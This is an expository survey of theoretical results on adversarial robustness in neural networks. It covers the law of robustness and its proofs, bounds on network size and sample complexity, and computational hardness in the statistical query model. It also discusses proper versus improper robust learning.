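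Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Feature Purification*, partly answer the complaint about artificial data by using sparse coding, a common model of images and sound in which each input combines a few patterns from a large collection. The label depends on a weighted sum of the patterns' strengths, so a linear classifier can be accurate. They prove that no linear classifier or low-degree polynomial reaches meaningful robust accuracy on this task, whatever the training method. The same holds for the neural tangent kernel, a simplified network whose features do not change during training. An adversary can add a faint trace of every pattern, and these models cannot filter out faint signals. A two-layer ReLU network can, because its units can set small inputs to zero, much as rounding does in Nakkiran's task.

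This network is almost perfectly robust after adversarial training but has almost no robust accuracy after ordinary training, even with unlimited data. The linear models fail on this task because they are too simple, but that cannot explain why the network fails after ordinary training. Practical networks can already suppress faint signals, so if they lack capacity, the problem would have to be their size.

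## How many parameters a robust network needs

The main theoretical result on how large a robust network must be is the law of robustness, a lower bound on the number of parameters needed to fit noisy data with a smooth function. Smooth here means having a small Lipschitz constant L, measured in ℓ2. Suppose the labels are +1 and −1, and the sign of a network's real-valued output decides the class. If the output at some input is +1, no perturbation shorter than 1/L can bring it to 0 and change the class. A smaller L therefore guarantees robustness to larger perturbations.

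### The conjecture for two-layer networks

Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj (2020), in *A law of robustness for two-layers neural networks*, considered networks with one hidden layer of k neurons. The n training inputs are random points on a sphere of radius 1 in d dimensions, and each label is a coin toss. They conjectured that, with high probability, every such network that fits all the labels has

L ≥ c · √(n/k)

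for some constant c, whatever the size of its weights. Fitting the labels without regard to smoothness takes only about n/d neurons, and at that size the conjectured bound is of order √d. To keep L constant, a network would need about n neurons, one for every training example. It would have to be d times larger than a network that merely fits the data.

One neuron per example is also enough. In high dimensions, random points on the sphere are nearly at right angles to one another, so the inner product xᵢ · x is 1 at the training point xᵢ and close to 0 at all the others. The network

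f(x) = Σ 10 · yᵢ · ReLU(xᵢ · x − 0.9)

therefore outputs the correct label at every training point, and its Lipschitz constant is at most 10. If the conjecture is true, this crude design is within a constant factor of the best possible.

For sizes in between, Bubeck and colleagues let each of the k neurons handle a group of n/k examples. Ignoring logarithmic factors, this gives a Lipschitz constant of order n/k, which is larger than the conjectured √(n/k). With n = 10,000 and k = 1,000, for example, n/k is 10 and √(n/k) is about 3.2. They proved the conjecture only in special cases, such as when n is about equal to d. They also trained networks on random data of increasing dimension and measured the steepest slope at a sample of points. As the conjecture predicts, the slope stayed roughly constant with n neurons and grew in proportion to √d with 10n/d neurons.

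### The general theorem

A year later, Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved a bound for almost any class of functions with p adjustable parameters, including deep networks. Let σ² be the noise level, the average variance of the label once the input is known. If a function in the class has a mean squared error on the training data of at most σ² − ε, then with high probability

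L ≥ (ε/σ) · √(nd/p)

up to constant and logarithmic factors. A two-layer network with k neurons has about kd parameters, and putting p = kd into the formula gives back √(n/k).

For n = 10,000 examples in d = 100 dimensions, nd is one million, and the bound scales as follows.

| Parameters | Neurons, if the network has two layers | √(nd/p) |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 10 |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 3.2 |
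| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 1 |

These figures show how the bound changes with size, but the constants would shift all of them. A Lipschitz constant of 10 guarantees robustness only to perturbations shorter than 0.1, while two random points on the sphere are about 1.4 apart. The bound is uninformative by the last row because any function that equals +1 at one point and −1 at another point 1.4 away has a Lipschitz constant of at least 1.4, however many parameters it has.

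### Why small classes of smooth functions cannot fit noise

The proof starts with a single function f, fixed before anyone sees the data. Suppose again that the labels are coin tosses and that f has to match them exactly. The average value of f over the input distribution is at least 1 away from either +1 or −1. Say it is 0 or less, so that f has to rise by at least 1 above its average wherever the label is +1. Isoperimetry makes this rare, because for every t

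Pr[ |f(x) − average| ≥ t ] ≤ 2 · e^(−dt²/(2cL²))

where c is a constant that depends on the distribution. With t = 1 and constants ignored, f reaches +1 with a probability of about e^(−d/L²). About half of the training examples have the label +1 and they are independent, so the chance that f fits them all is about e^(−nd/L²). In the example with n = 10,000 and d = 100, a function with L = 2 has a chance of about e^(−250,000).

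A class with many functions has many chances. By the union bound, the probability that at least one of N functions fits is at most N times the probability for a single one, which is

e^(log N − nd/L²)

The probability that any of N functions with Lipschitz constant at most L fits the labels of n examples in d dimensions is tiny unless log N is at least about nd/L². A network has infinitely many parameter settings, but similar settings give nearly the same function, so it is enough to count a finite grid of them. If a thousand values for each of the p parameters suffice, N is 1,000ᵖ and log N is about 7p. For p = 10,000 this is 70,000, far below the 250,000 that nd/L² equals when L = 2, so almost certainly no such function fits the labels. For p = 1,000,000 it is 7 million, and the argument no longer rules out a fit. In general, a fit becomes possible only when p is at least about nd/L², which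 is the law of robustness rearranged.

When the labels are only partly random, Bubeck and Sellke split each one into its expected value given the input and a noise term zᵢ. They show that a function f can have training error ε below the noise level only if the average of zᵢ · f(xᵢ) is at least ε/4, so its outputs must correlate with the noise. A fixed smooth function is nearly constant on most inputs, so its outputs hardly correlate with the noise, and the rest of the proof is the same.

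### A construction that reaches the bound

Some functions with about nd parameters do fit the data smoothly. If all training points are at least 1 apart, as random points on a high-dimensional sphere are, one can put a cone-shaped bump at each of them:

f(x) = Σ yᵢ · max(0, 1 − 2‖x − xᵢ‖)

Each bump has height 1 and radius ½, so no two overlap, and the Lipschitz constant is 2. Specifying the function requires storing the d coordinates and the label of every training point, which is n(d + 1) numbers, or 1,010,000 in the example.

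Bubeck and Sellke adapt the same idea to smaller p by first projecting the inputs onto p/n dimensions. With 100,000 parameters, the inputs in the example go from 100 dimensions to 10. Distances shrink to about √(10/100) = 0.32 of their original size, so the bumps have to be about 3.2 times steeper, as the law predicts. This works if the number of remaining dimensions is at least of the order of log n, which is 9.2 here. The bound is therefore close to the best possible over nearly the whole range from n to nd parameters, although the functions that reach it are not ordinary neural networks.

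Compressing a large network does not avoid the law either. Bubeck and Sellke show that if all but s of a trained network's parameters are set to zero, s replaces p in the bound, and the original number of parameters enters only through a logarithm. For a network with D layers, their general bound is weaker by a factor of √D, but this loss nearly disappears if the weight matrices are not too large.

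### Label noise

The theorem would be false without label noise. If a linear function with a small slope produced the labels, a linear model with d parameters could fit any number of examples perfectly and smoothly.

The law applies only to models whose training error is below the noise level. Suppose the label in some region is +1 with probability 0.9 and −1 with probability 0.1. The best prediction there is the average, 0.8, which has a mean squared error of 0.36. No model can do better on new data, and a model with a lower training error has fitted some of the random flips. Bubeck and Sellke point out that the law doesn't apply if training stops when the error reaches the noise level, and that Rice, Wong and Kolter had already found that early stopping helps adversarially trained networks.

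Real datasets contain some noise, and one estimate is that about 3.3 per cent of the labels in widely used datasets are wrong. Bubeck and Sellke tentatively read σ² more broadly, as the part of a task that reasonably good models still get wrong. Their estimates of how large robust networks for MNIST and ImageNet would have to be depend on this reading. The theorem does not cover it, because a rare kind of photograph may be hard to classify even if its label is not random.

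### Very large weights

The theorem also requires that no parameter is larger than some polynomial in n and d. The union bound requires a finite grid of parameter settings, whose size depends on the range of each parameter. A polynomial range adds only a logarithmic factor, but an unlimited range would make the grid infinite.

In the most extreme case, a single parameter could hold all the information by selecting an entry from a numbered list of functions that approximates every smooth function on the input space. Bubeck and Sellke built a three-layer network this way, with every weight fixed except one, which selects among 2^(2^d) functions. Each function has a Lipschitz constant of order d^(3/2), and with high probability one of them matches at least three quarters of the random labels on as many as 2^d/100 points. For d = 100 and 10²⁰ examples, the law with p = 1 would require a Lipschitz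 constant of order 10¹¹, but the network's is of order 1,000. Bubeck and Sellke do not know how to write down the activation function the network relies on, so it is far from any network in use.

The original conjecture allowed weights of any size, so the 2021 theorem did not settle it. Shmalo (2026), in *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights*, proves it up to one logarithmic factor for ReLU and every other piecewise-linear activation. Each ReLU neuron bends the function along a flat boundary. Bends along different boundaries cannot cancel, because a typical point on one boundary lies on no other boundary. The slope is at most L on either side, so it can change by at most 2L at each bend. Merging neurons that share a boundary therefore gives a description of every smooth function in the class using numbers of limited size, however large the original weights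 were. Shmalo covers these descriptions with a grid, so the original weights do not enter the count.

The same argument fails for smooth activations, because two neurons with huge opposite weights can nearly cancel and still leave a smooth function. The conjecture remains open for these activations for most network sizes. It is also unknown whether two-layer networks with far fewer than n neurons can reach √(n/k).

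### Data without isoperimetry

The factor d in the law comes from isoperimetry. If all inputs lie on one line through 100-dimensional space, a smooth function can change gradually along the line and take very different values on large shares of the data, and the other 99 dimensions make no difference. Gaussian distributions and uniform distributions on spheres and cubes satisfy isoperimetry. The theorem also covers mixtures of such distributions, as long as there are far fewer clusters than examples. This is useful because classes of images may form separate clusters. For data on certain curved surfaces inside a larger space, the surface's dimension replaces d in the law. If the distribution satisfies only the Poincaré inequality, which is weaker, Bubeck and Sellke expect a bound of n√d/p. In the example with 100,000 parameters, this lowers the figure from 3.2 to 1.

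Wu, Huang and Zhang (2023), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, drop the assumption entirely. For any distribution on a ball of radius 1, they prove a bound of order

√(n/p)

which lacks the factor √d. This is a large loss. The expression exceeds 1 only when p is smaller than n, and so few parameters are generally not enough to fit n noisy labels at all. Above that size it adds nothing, because a function that equals +1 and −1 at two points of the ball has a Lipschitz constant of at least 1 anyway.

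Wu and colleagues present this result as confirming the two-layer conjecture for networks with moderate weights. However, their bound uses the number of parameters, p, where the conjecture uses the number of neurons, k. For a network with k neurons, their bound is about √(n/(kd)), which is smaller than the conjectured one by a factor of √d. They also suggest that about n parameters may be enough to fit general data smoothly. Their theorem does not rule this out, but a weaker lower bound is not evidence that smaller networks are enough.

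Their second theorem applies to functions with any number of parameters and gives a bound on L of order n^(1/d). As n grows, the points crowd together inside the ball, and a function that fits noisy labels has to change quickly between neighbours. They conclude that too much data can hurt robustness and suggest reducing the training set in some cases. The case for this advice is weaker because the theorem applies only to models that fit the noise and because its constants are large. Even in 10 dimensions, its explicit formula requires more than 10²⁸ examples for the bound to reach 1.

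### What a small Lipschitz constant leaves open

The law gives a necessary size. A network with nd parameters may be able to fit its data smoothly, but the theorem doesn't imply that training will find such a solution. Both kinds of explanation can therefore be right. Robustness may be impossible for networks below some size, and gradient descent may miss the robust solutions that larger networks have.

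The law also relates training error to the function's steepest slope anywhere (its Lipschitz constant), and neither measures adversarial loss on new data. A function that is flat except for a narrow spike at each mislabelled training point has a large Lipschitz constant. But on a high-dimensional sphere, nearly all new inputs are more than 1 away from every spike, so a small perturbation almost never reaches one. Bubeck and Sellke note that a function can fit all its data while its average squared slope is exponentially small. A network smaller than the law requires must therefore be steep somewhere, but it can still be robust on typical inputs.

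In the other direction, the bump function above is smooth and fits every training label, but it outputs 0 on nearly all new inputs. Smoothness does help with generalization when the class is small. Bubeck and Sellke restate their law as a limit on the difference between the error on training data and the error on new data, which for functions with Lipschitz constant L is at most of order

L · √(p/(nd))

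plus a term that shrinks as 1/√n. If p is far below nd/L², the two errors are nearly equal. No model can get below the noise level on new data, so none of these can do so on its training data either. This limit concerns ordinary error, and Bubeck and Sellke call the relation between their law and robust generalization "a fantastic open problem".

### Robust test accuracy can take exponential size

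Li, Jin and colleagues (2022) study the adversarial loss directly in *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult*. They assume that the two classes are at least 2ε apart, the kind of separation that Yang and colleagues measured in image datasets. They show that a ReLU network with nd parameters, up to logarithmic factors, is enough for robustness on n training examples. This is the same order as in the law of robustness, although they count misclassified examples instead of measuring the Lipschitz constant.

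To be robust on new data, a network can need a number of parameters exponential in the input dimension d, even when a linear classifier makes no errors on unperturbed inputs. In an example with d = 100 and ε = 0.1, the first 99 coordinates of each input give its position on a grid with 5 values per coordinate, which has about 10⁶⁹ positions. Each position holds one point, and an arbitrary table assigns that point to one of two classes. The last coordinate is slightly above ½ for one class and slightly below ½ for the other.

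A linear classifier can separate the classes by comparing the last coordinate with ½. A robust classifier also exists, because points in different classes occupy different grid positions and are therefore at least 0.2 apart in ℓ∞ distance. But the last coordinate is fragile, like the giveaway coordinate in Nakkiran's second construction. Once an adversary sets it to ½, the classifier has to reproduce nearly the whole table. A network with few parameters can produce only a limited number of different tables, so some tables cannot be closely approximated by any small network. Li and colleagues prove that the network needs at least on the order of (1/(2ε))^((d−1)/6) parameters, which is about 3 × 10¹¹ in this example, up to an unknown constant factor. Any smaller network has an adversarial loss above a fixed positive level. The argument extends to other kinds of models, because it uses only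 a limit on how many labellings a model with a given number of parameters can produce.

The labels have no pattern, as in Nakkiran's construction, so the example is a poor model of photographs. It also doesn't isolate capacity as the cause, because a million training points give a learner no information about the classes at the other positions. Robust learning would therefore take an exponential amount of data even with an unlimited network. Li and colleagues conjecture that poor robust accuracy on real test data comes from the limited expressive power of networks rather than from the algorithms. Their theorem shows that this can happen, but not that it happens with images.

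They also consider data on a surface of low dimension k inside the larger space. Many researchers believe images lie on such a surface. A network whose size is exponential in k, with additional logarithmic factors in the exponent, can then be robust, and they prove a lower bound that is also exponential in k. Their definition allows only perturbations that keep the input on the surface, whereas attacks on image classifiers change pixels freely. The lower bound also requires the classes to be very close together. Li and colleagues cite a study that compressed MNIST images to about 10 numbers. With k = 10, d = 784 and the distance of 0.737 that Yang and colleagues measured between MNIST classes, the lower bound is below 1, so it doesn't rule out any network for MNIST.

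### An attempt to connect the law with robust generalization

*Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) addresses the open problem. It mainly uses Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the best function in a class can match random signs attached to the data. Functions from a class with low complexity cannot perform much better on their training data than on new data.

The argument has three steps. First, let ρ be the size of the perturbation. If a function has a mean squared error of at most σ² − ε on the training data, its error on attacked training data is at most

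( √(σ² − ε) + Lρ )²

because a perturbation can change the output by at most Lρ. Second, its error on attacked new data is at least σ², since no function can predict the noise. With random labels (σ² = 1), ε = 0.75, L = 2 and ρ = 0.1, the error under attack is at most 0.49 on the training data and at least 1 on new data. Third, Rademacher complexity limits how large this gap can be, and for functions on d-dimensional data the limit is of order L/n^(1/d). Comparing the gap with the limit gives a lower bound on L.

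For the class of all smooth functions, More and colleagues report that the Lipschitz constant L must grow at least as fast as n^(1/d), the same rate Wu and colleagues found for ordinary training error. They then restrict the class to functions whose average squared loss under attack is at most r. The resulting bound depends on ρ and √(r/n), and they conclude that this restriction changes the order of the Lipschitz bound.

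That conclusion is stronger than the mathematics supports. If ρ stays fixed while n grows, their bound for the smaller class approaches

L ≥ ( σ − √(σ² − ε) ) / ρ

and stops growing. But every function in the smaller class also belongs to the larger one, so the n^(1/d) bound of Wu and colleagues still applies to it. The change of order therefore comes from the method of proof, whose estimate of the gap becomes useless once Lρ is large. It does not show that functions with low robust loss can be smoother. The same weakness affects the argument for the larger class, where the growth rate for a fixed ρ depends on the earlier theorem.

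The bound is also uninformative for datasets of realistic size. It requires ε to exceed several error terms, one of which is a constant times n^(−1/d). In 100 dimensions, n^(−1/d) falls to 0.1 only with 10¹⁰⁰ examples. The paper contains no experiments and covers only squared loss, whereas researchers usually measure robust accuracy on classification tasks.

Most importantly for the question of size, the bound does not include the number of parameters p. More and colleagues acknowledge this and write that p would enter only with a further assumption about the data, such as isoperimetry. Their result links fitting noise to a gap between robust training and test error, but it does not determine how large a network must be to achieve low adversarial loss on new data.

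## Enough data but too much computation

A network large enough to represent a robust classifier can still fail to learn it, either because the examples contain too little information to identify it or because extracting that information takes too much computation. In 2018, Bubeck and colleagues listed four possible explanations for adversarial examples and argued that the obstacle is limited computation rather than limited data. They proved that, under certain assumptions, relatively few examples are enough to identify a robust classifier. They also constructed a task on which a large family of algorithms needs an exponential amount of computation to find one.

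### A task where robustness takes more examples

The argument that data are the bottleneck has a clear model behind it. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018), describe a task in which a robust classifier takes far more examples to learn than an accurate one. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and an input with d coordinates is

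x = y · θ + σ · (standard normal noise)

where θ is an unknown vector of length √d. The learner has to work out the direction of θ from examples.

When d = 10,000, σ = 5 and every coordinate of θ is +1 or −1, a single training example multiplied by its label gives usable weights for a linear classifier. Each weight is mostly noise, but this noise is independent of the noise in a new input, so their products largely cancel when summed over 10,000 coordinates. For a new input of class +1, the score has a mean of about 10,000 and a standard deviation of about 2,600, and the classifier mislabels fewer than one input in 1,000.

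Because the classifier is linear, an adversary can lower its score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. Noise inflates this sum to about 41,000, so at ε = 0.5 the score, which averages 10,000, falls by about 20,000 and almost every answer is wrong. Averaging several examples reduces the noise in the weights without changing the mean score.

| Training examples | Adversary's shift at ε = 0.5 | Adversarial loss |
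|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20,300 | over 99.9% |
| 4 | 10,800 | about 70% |
| 9 | 7,800 | about 1% |
| 25 | 5,800 | under one in a million |

Averaging n examples reduces the noise in each weight from σ to σ/√n, so the number of examples needed grows with σ². Schmidt and colleagues set σ to a small multiple of d^(1/4), which is about the most noise at which one example is still enough for a standard loss of 1 per cent. The number of examples needed for robustness then grows as ε²√d.

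They also prove a nearly matching lower bound for every learning algorithm, linear or not, even with unlimited computation. In this version, the coordinates of θ are drawn at random from a normal distribution. After a small number n of examples, the best estimate of each coordinate has a typical size of √n/σ. If this is well below ε, the adversary can subtract the estimate from every coordinate, so what the learner knows about θ no longer helps. No algorithm can do much better than guessing until n exceeds the order of ε²√d / log d.

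A companion task resembles Nakkiran's first construction, except that the learner must learn which value of each coordinate indicates which class. Linear classifiers again need many examples to be robust, but a classifier that rounds first needs only one. A dataset that is too small for one family of models can therefore be large enough for a slightly richer family.

Experiments on images are consistent with parts of this. MNIST pixels are mostly close to black or white, and adding a rounding layer to the network greatly reduced the number of training examples needed for robustness. On SVHN, ordinary accuracy levelled off with fewer training examples than robust accuracy did. Adversarially trained networks overfitted on CIFAR-10, and Schmidt and colleagues suggest that the dataset may be too small to train a standard convolutional network robustly.

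### Choosing from a finite list of classifiers

Bubeck and colleagues respond that a factor of √d is modest, and that data requirements stay modest in much more general settings. Suppose the learner knows that the data come from one of many possible distributions, each with a robust classifier, and let F be the list of those classifiers. The learner picks the classifier in F with the lowest adversarial loss on the training examples. This rule is called robust empirical risk minimisation, and adversarial training is a practical approximation to it.

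To see why this rule works, suppose one classifier on the list is perfectly robust and the goal is an adversarial loss of at most 5 per cent. A classifier whose loss on some class exceeds 5 per cent has a chance of at most 0.95ⁿ of withstanding every attack on n examples of that class. By the union bound, the chance that any such classifier among N does so is at most N · 0.95ⁿ. If N is 2^3072, with one bit for each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image, about 42,000 examples per class are enough to make this unlikely.

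The general theorem also covers lists whose best classifier has some adversarial loss δ. To find a classifier with a loss of at most δ + δ′, the learner needs, up to a constant factor,

n = 4 · (δ + δ′)/δ′² · ln |F|

examples per class. With δ = 0, δ′ = 0.05 and 2^3072 candidates, this comes to about 170,000. Because the formula contains only the logarithm of the list's length, squaring the number of candidates merely doubles the number of examples. The task of Schmidt and colleagues amounts to a list of about 2^d distributions, so the theorem guarantees robust learning from on the order of d examples.

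The theorem covers only the number of examples needed, not the computation. The number 2^3072 has 925 digits, so no computer could test the candidates one by one. Even testing a single candidate may be hard. Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Hardness of Robust Classification*, point out that inputs with real-valued coordinates have infinitely many perturbations, and that it is unclear how to compute the adversarial loss in general.

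Most natural families of distributions are continuous, so Bubeck and colleagues extend the theorem with covering numbers. A covering number is the number of members of a family needed for every member to be close to at least one of them. A robust classifier stays almost as robust if we move a small share of the probability anywhere, or all of it by a short distance. A learner therefore only has to choose among classifiers for a finite grid of distributions. If a neural network with m weights and ℓ layers can generate images close to those of each class, the logarithm of the grid's size is at most of order m · ℓ, times a logarithmic factor.

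This is evidence against an exponential need for data, but it does not show that existing datasets are large enough. For a generator with 10 million weights and 10 layers, the bound at δ′ = 0.05 is around 20 billion examples if the unspecified constant is near 1, while CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. Fewer than 20 billion may be enough in practice, since the theorem gives only an upper bound on the number needed.

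The assumption of a short list also matters. For the arbitrary table in Li and colleagues' grid example, the list has about 2^(10⁶⁹) members, so the theorem requires more than 10⁶⁹ examples.

### Algorithms that see only averages

Mathematicians can rarely prove that no efficient algorithm solves a problem, so they usually assume that some other problem is hard or restrict the kind of algorithm. Bubeck and colleagues restrict it to Kearns's statistical query (SQ) model. In this model, the learner submits a function h that gives every input a value between 0 and 1, and it receives the average of h over each class with an error of at most τ. It never sees individual examples. Later queries can depend on earlier answers, and the learner then outputs a classifier.

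Gradient descent fits this description. It updates each parameter using the derivative of the loss, computed separately on each example and averaged over the data. After rescaling, that average is a statistical query. Adversarial training fits too, because the loss at the worst perturbation of an example depends on no other example. The SQ model doesn't limit the time it takes to compute h, so a lower bound in this model holds even for adversarial training with perfect attacks. Logistic regression and support vector machines, two standard ways of finding linear classifiers, are also SQ algorithms.

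With real data, a learner can answer T queries to precision τ using about T/τ² examples, so a precision of 0.01 takes about 10,000 examples per query.

### Building the hard task

Bubeck and colleagues' task keeps two classes far apart while making them look the same to almost every average. In one dimension, this is possible because quite different distributions can have the same moments, which are the averages of x, x², x³ and so on. A small example is

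A: −1 or +1, with probability 1/2 each  
B: 0 with probability 2/3, and −√3 or +√3 with probability 1/6 each

A and B both have mean 0, variance 1 and third moment 0, like the standard normal distribution. Any polynomial of degree up to three therefore has the same average under all three distributions. Yet every possible value of A is at least 0.73 from every possible value of B.

A learner could still tell these two apart by their fourth moments, which are 1 and 3. With larger sets of points, their fourth moments can match too. Gauss–Hermite quadrature, a classical method for approximating integrals, gives m points for A and m + 1 for B such that both match the first 2m − 1 moments of the normal distribution. The distance between the two sets shrinks slowly, in proportion to 1/√m. Bubeck and colleagues then add a little normal noise to the points, so that both distributions have smooth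 densities, and rescale them to keep the moments the same.

The next step hides this difference along k secret, perpendicular directions in a space of d dimensions. Along each hidden direction, class 0 inputs follow A and class 1 inputs follow B. Along every other direction, both classes follow the normal distribution. The gaps along the hidden directions combine by Pythagoras' theorem, so typical inputs of different classes are at least on the order of √(k/m) apart. With 100 hidden directions, the small example above would give a distance of at least 7.3 before blurring.

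Anyone who knows the hidden directions can classify robustly by measuring the input's position along each one and checking whether most positions lie near the points of A or those of B. An adversary has to shift many positions at once to change the result.

So far, the task is hard to learn even without an adversary. The last step makes standard learning trivial by adding a coordinate that reveals the class. Like the one in Nakkiran's second construction, it equals 0 for class 0 and ρ for class 1. Ordinary methods quickly find a linear classifier that uses this coordinate and makes no errors. An adversary with ε larger than ρ can erase this difference, and then only the hidden directions distinguish the classes.

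The task also reproduces the contrast between random and adversarial perturbations. Random noise of a given Euclidean length spreads over all d coordinates, so it typically changes the giveaway coordinate by only about 1/√d of that length. With d = 10,000, noise of length 2ρ changes it by about 0.02ρ. For attacks measured per coordinate, Bubeck and colleagues apply a fixed transformation that mixes all coordinates, which turns the giveaway into a faint pattern of strength ρ across the whole input.

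### Why averages do not reveal the hidden directions

Let a be the average of any query h if the inputs were normally distributed in every direction. The hidden structure moves the average away from a only if h responds to the hidden directions. A high-dimensional space contains an enormous number of candidate subspaces that are nearly at right angles to one another. Bubeck and colleagues use a family of 2^(d^c) of them, for some constant c above 0.

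Suppose there is only one hidden direction. Two candidates for it, unit vectors u and v, would each make the data deviate from a normal distribution in a different way. If the first r moments match those of the normal distribution, the overlap between the two deviations is at most of order (u · v)^(r+1). In 10,000 dimensions, u · v is typically about 0.01, so with three matching moments the overlap is at most of order 10⁻⁸. With so little overlap, no single function can detect more than a small fraction of the candidates. For most choices of the hidden subspace, every answer the learner gets can therefore be the same as if both classes were normally distributed, so it learns nothing about the label.

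Each query rules out few candidates, so the learner needs exponentially many queries. The theorem holds even if the precision τ is exponentially fine, which is finer than any dataset of polynomial size could provide. But the learner needs only a modest amount of data. The logarithm of the number of candidate subspaces is at most of order d, so robust empirical risk minimisation finds a robust classifier from on the order of d examples, if the learner can carry out the search.

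Some algorithms fall outside the SQ model. One is the nearest-neighbour rule, which compares individual examples. Bubeck and colleagues expect it to need exponentially many examples for their task, because distances to the two classes have nearly the same distribution. A more serious exception is Gaussian elimination, which easily solves linear equations over finite fields, a problem that is exponentially hard with statistical queries. They know of no other kind of problem with such a gap. They believe that their task, whose inputs are real numbers, is hard for every efficient algorithm, but they cannot prove it.

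### The size of the guaranteed margin

In the 2019 version of the paper, which adds Lee as an author, Bubeck and colleagues state that a robust classifier exists for perturbations of ℓ2 size up to log^0.49 d, while the inputs have a length of about √d. Ignoring constants, this limit is 2.8 for d = 3,072, where the inputs have a length of about 55, and 3.6 for d = 1,000,000, where the length is 1,000. The limit thus grows with d but shrinks as a fraction of the input's length. Efficient learning can fail for far smaller perturbations, because ρ can be any positive number.

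It is hard to make the margin larger with this construction. Using more hidden directions widens the gap between the classes but makes the structure easier to detect. Matching more moments hides the structure better but brings the points of A and B closer together. The 2018 version leaves open how wide the gap must be before an efficient algorithm can always find a classifier that resists perturbations of size 1. The 2019 version also contains a task based on cryptography, with a margin proportional to √d.

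### Where the difficulty comes from

Without the giveaway coordinate, the hard task would be just as hard for a learner who faces no adversary. Gourdeau and colleagues generalize this observation to any learning problem on bit strings that no efficient algorithm can solve. They replace each bit with 2k + 1 copies and add the correct label as a final giveaway bit. An adversary who may flip k bits can corrupt the giveaway bit but cannot change the majority in any block of copies, so a classifier is robust if it takes the majority in each block and then solves the original problem.

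An efficient robust learner for the new task would also solve the original problem. We could convert the original examples to the new format, run the robust learner, and use its classifier with a random final bit. This proof requires only that some hard learning problem exists. It doesn't rely on the SQ model or any particular cryptographic assumption.

Like Nakkiran's second construction, this one explains fragile image classifiers only if photographs contain easy clues that let a classifier avoid solving a hard problem. Here, that problem must also be intractable to learn. The theorem's version of this condition is too strong for CIFAR-10. On the theorem's hard task, an efficient learner under attack does hardly better than guessing. Guessing among CIFAR-10's ten classes would give 10 per cent accuracy, but the adversarially trained network of Yang and colleagues classified 43.5 per cent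 of attacked test images correctly. Computational limits could still prevent higher robust accuracy, but the theorem does not describe such a partial limit.

### What counts as an error, and how much the adversary may change

How many examples robust learning needs also depends on how robustness is defined. Bubeck and colleagues' theorem uses the usual adversarial loss, which compares the prediction on the perturbed input with the correct label of the original input. Gourdeau and colleagues prefer to compare it with the correct label of the perturbed input. They point out that even the true rule can fail under the usual definition. If the label is the parity of some of the bits (whether the number of ones among them is odd or even), flipping one of those bits changes the correct label, so the true rule has an adversarial loss of 100 per cent.

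Their preferred definition avoids this problem but makes learning harder. Suppose the label is either the first or the second bit of the input, and the two bits are always equal in the data. No amount of data can show which rule is right. This doesn't affect ordinary accuracy, but an adversary who flips one of the two bits creates an input on which the rules disagree, so any answer is wrong under one of them. Every classifier therefore has an adversarial loss of at least 50 per cent for one of the rules.

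Gourdeau and colleagues extend the argument to every class of rules on bit strings except trivial ones, which contain either a single rule or two rules that disagree on every input. If the data can have any distribution, no nontrivial class is robustly learnable from a polynomial number of examples, even against an adversary who flips a single bit. Bubeck and colleagues' theorem still holds because it assumes that the learner can compute the adversarial loss on its training examples. Under the other definition, computing that loss requires the correct labels of perturbed inputs, which the training data do not include.

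With a fixed distribution, whether a robust classifier can be learned depends mainly on how many bits the adversary can flip. Gourdeau and colleagues consider rules that give the label 1 if every bit in some unknown set is 1, and inputs that are uniformly random strings of n bits. If the set has 40 bits, only about one input in a trillion has label 1, so a million examples will almost certainly all have label 0 and give almost no information about which bits are in the set. Without that information, the learner still makes hardly any errors on unaltered inputs. But at least half of all inputs have 20 or more ones among the 40 bits, so an adversary who can flip 20 bits can turn them into inputs with label 1, which the learner cannot identify.

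A polynomial number of examples is enough when the adversary can flip on the order of log n bits, but not when the number of bits it can flip grows faster than log n. These rules are easy to learn without an adversary, so the adversary's strength alone can cause a shortage of data, even for a very simple class.

### Learners that have to leave the class

Robust empirical risk minimisation always outputs a member of the class it searches, so it is a *proper* learner. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, prove that proper learners can fail on tasks that other learners can handle. They measure the richness of a class by its VC dimension, the largest number of points that its members can label in every possible way. For ordinary learning, a finite VC dimension guarantees that picking the classifier with the fewest training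 errors works, given enough data.

The counterexample uses 3m points, all labeled +1, whose perturbation ranges do not overlap. Each classifier in the class answers +1 everywhere except at m inputs, its flaws, where it answers −1. Each of these flaws is near a different one of the 3m points. No two classifiers share a flaw, which keeps the VC dimension of the class at 1 for every m. The data come only from the 2m points near which one particular classifier has no flaws.

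Suppose a proper learner has seen m of those 2m points. It has to choose a classifier with m flaws, and it has no information about which of the remaining 2m points never occur in the data. About half of the flaws end up near points that do occur, which gives an adversarial loss of about 25 per cent. A classifier that always outputs +1 would be perfectly robust, but it does not belong to the class. Montasser and colleagues combine such tasks for every m to obtain a single class that no proper learner can learn robustly from any fixed number of examples.

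For a single m, this agrees with Bubeck and colleagues' theorem. The logarithm of the number of classifiers is about 1.9m, so the theorem requires well over m examples.

If the learner may output a classifier from outside the class, every class with a finite VC dimension is robustly learnable. The 2019 proof uses a majority vote among members of the class, but its bound on the number of examples can be exponential in the VC dimension. *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (Montasser, 2026) reduces this to a linear dependence with a simpler algorithm. It draws many random samples with replacement from the training data, runs robust empirical risk minimisation on each, and predicts by a vote of the resulting classifiers. If some member of the class is perfectly robust, the adversarial loss after training on n examples is of order d/n, where d here stands for the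 VC dimension.

The adversary acts after the learner, so it can look for the particular flaw of a single classifier. Voting helps because one perturbation has to fool at least half of the classifiers at once. Montasser proves that, for most inputs, every possible perturbation fools only a small fraction of the classifiers.

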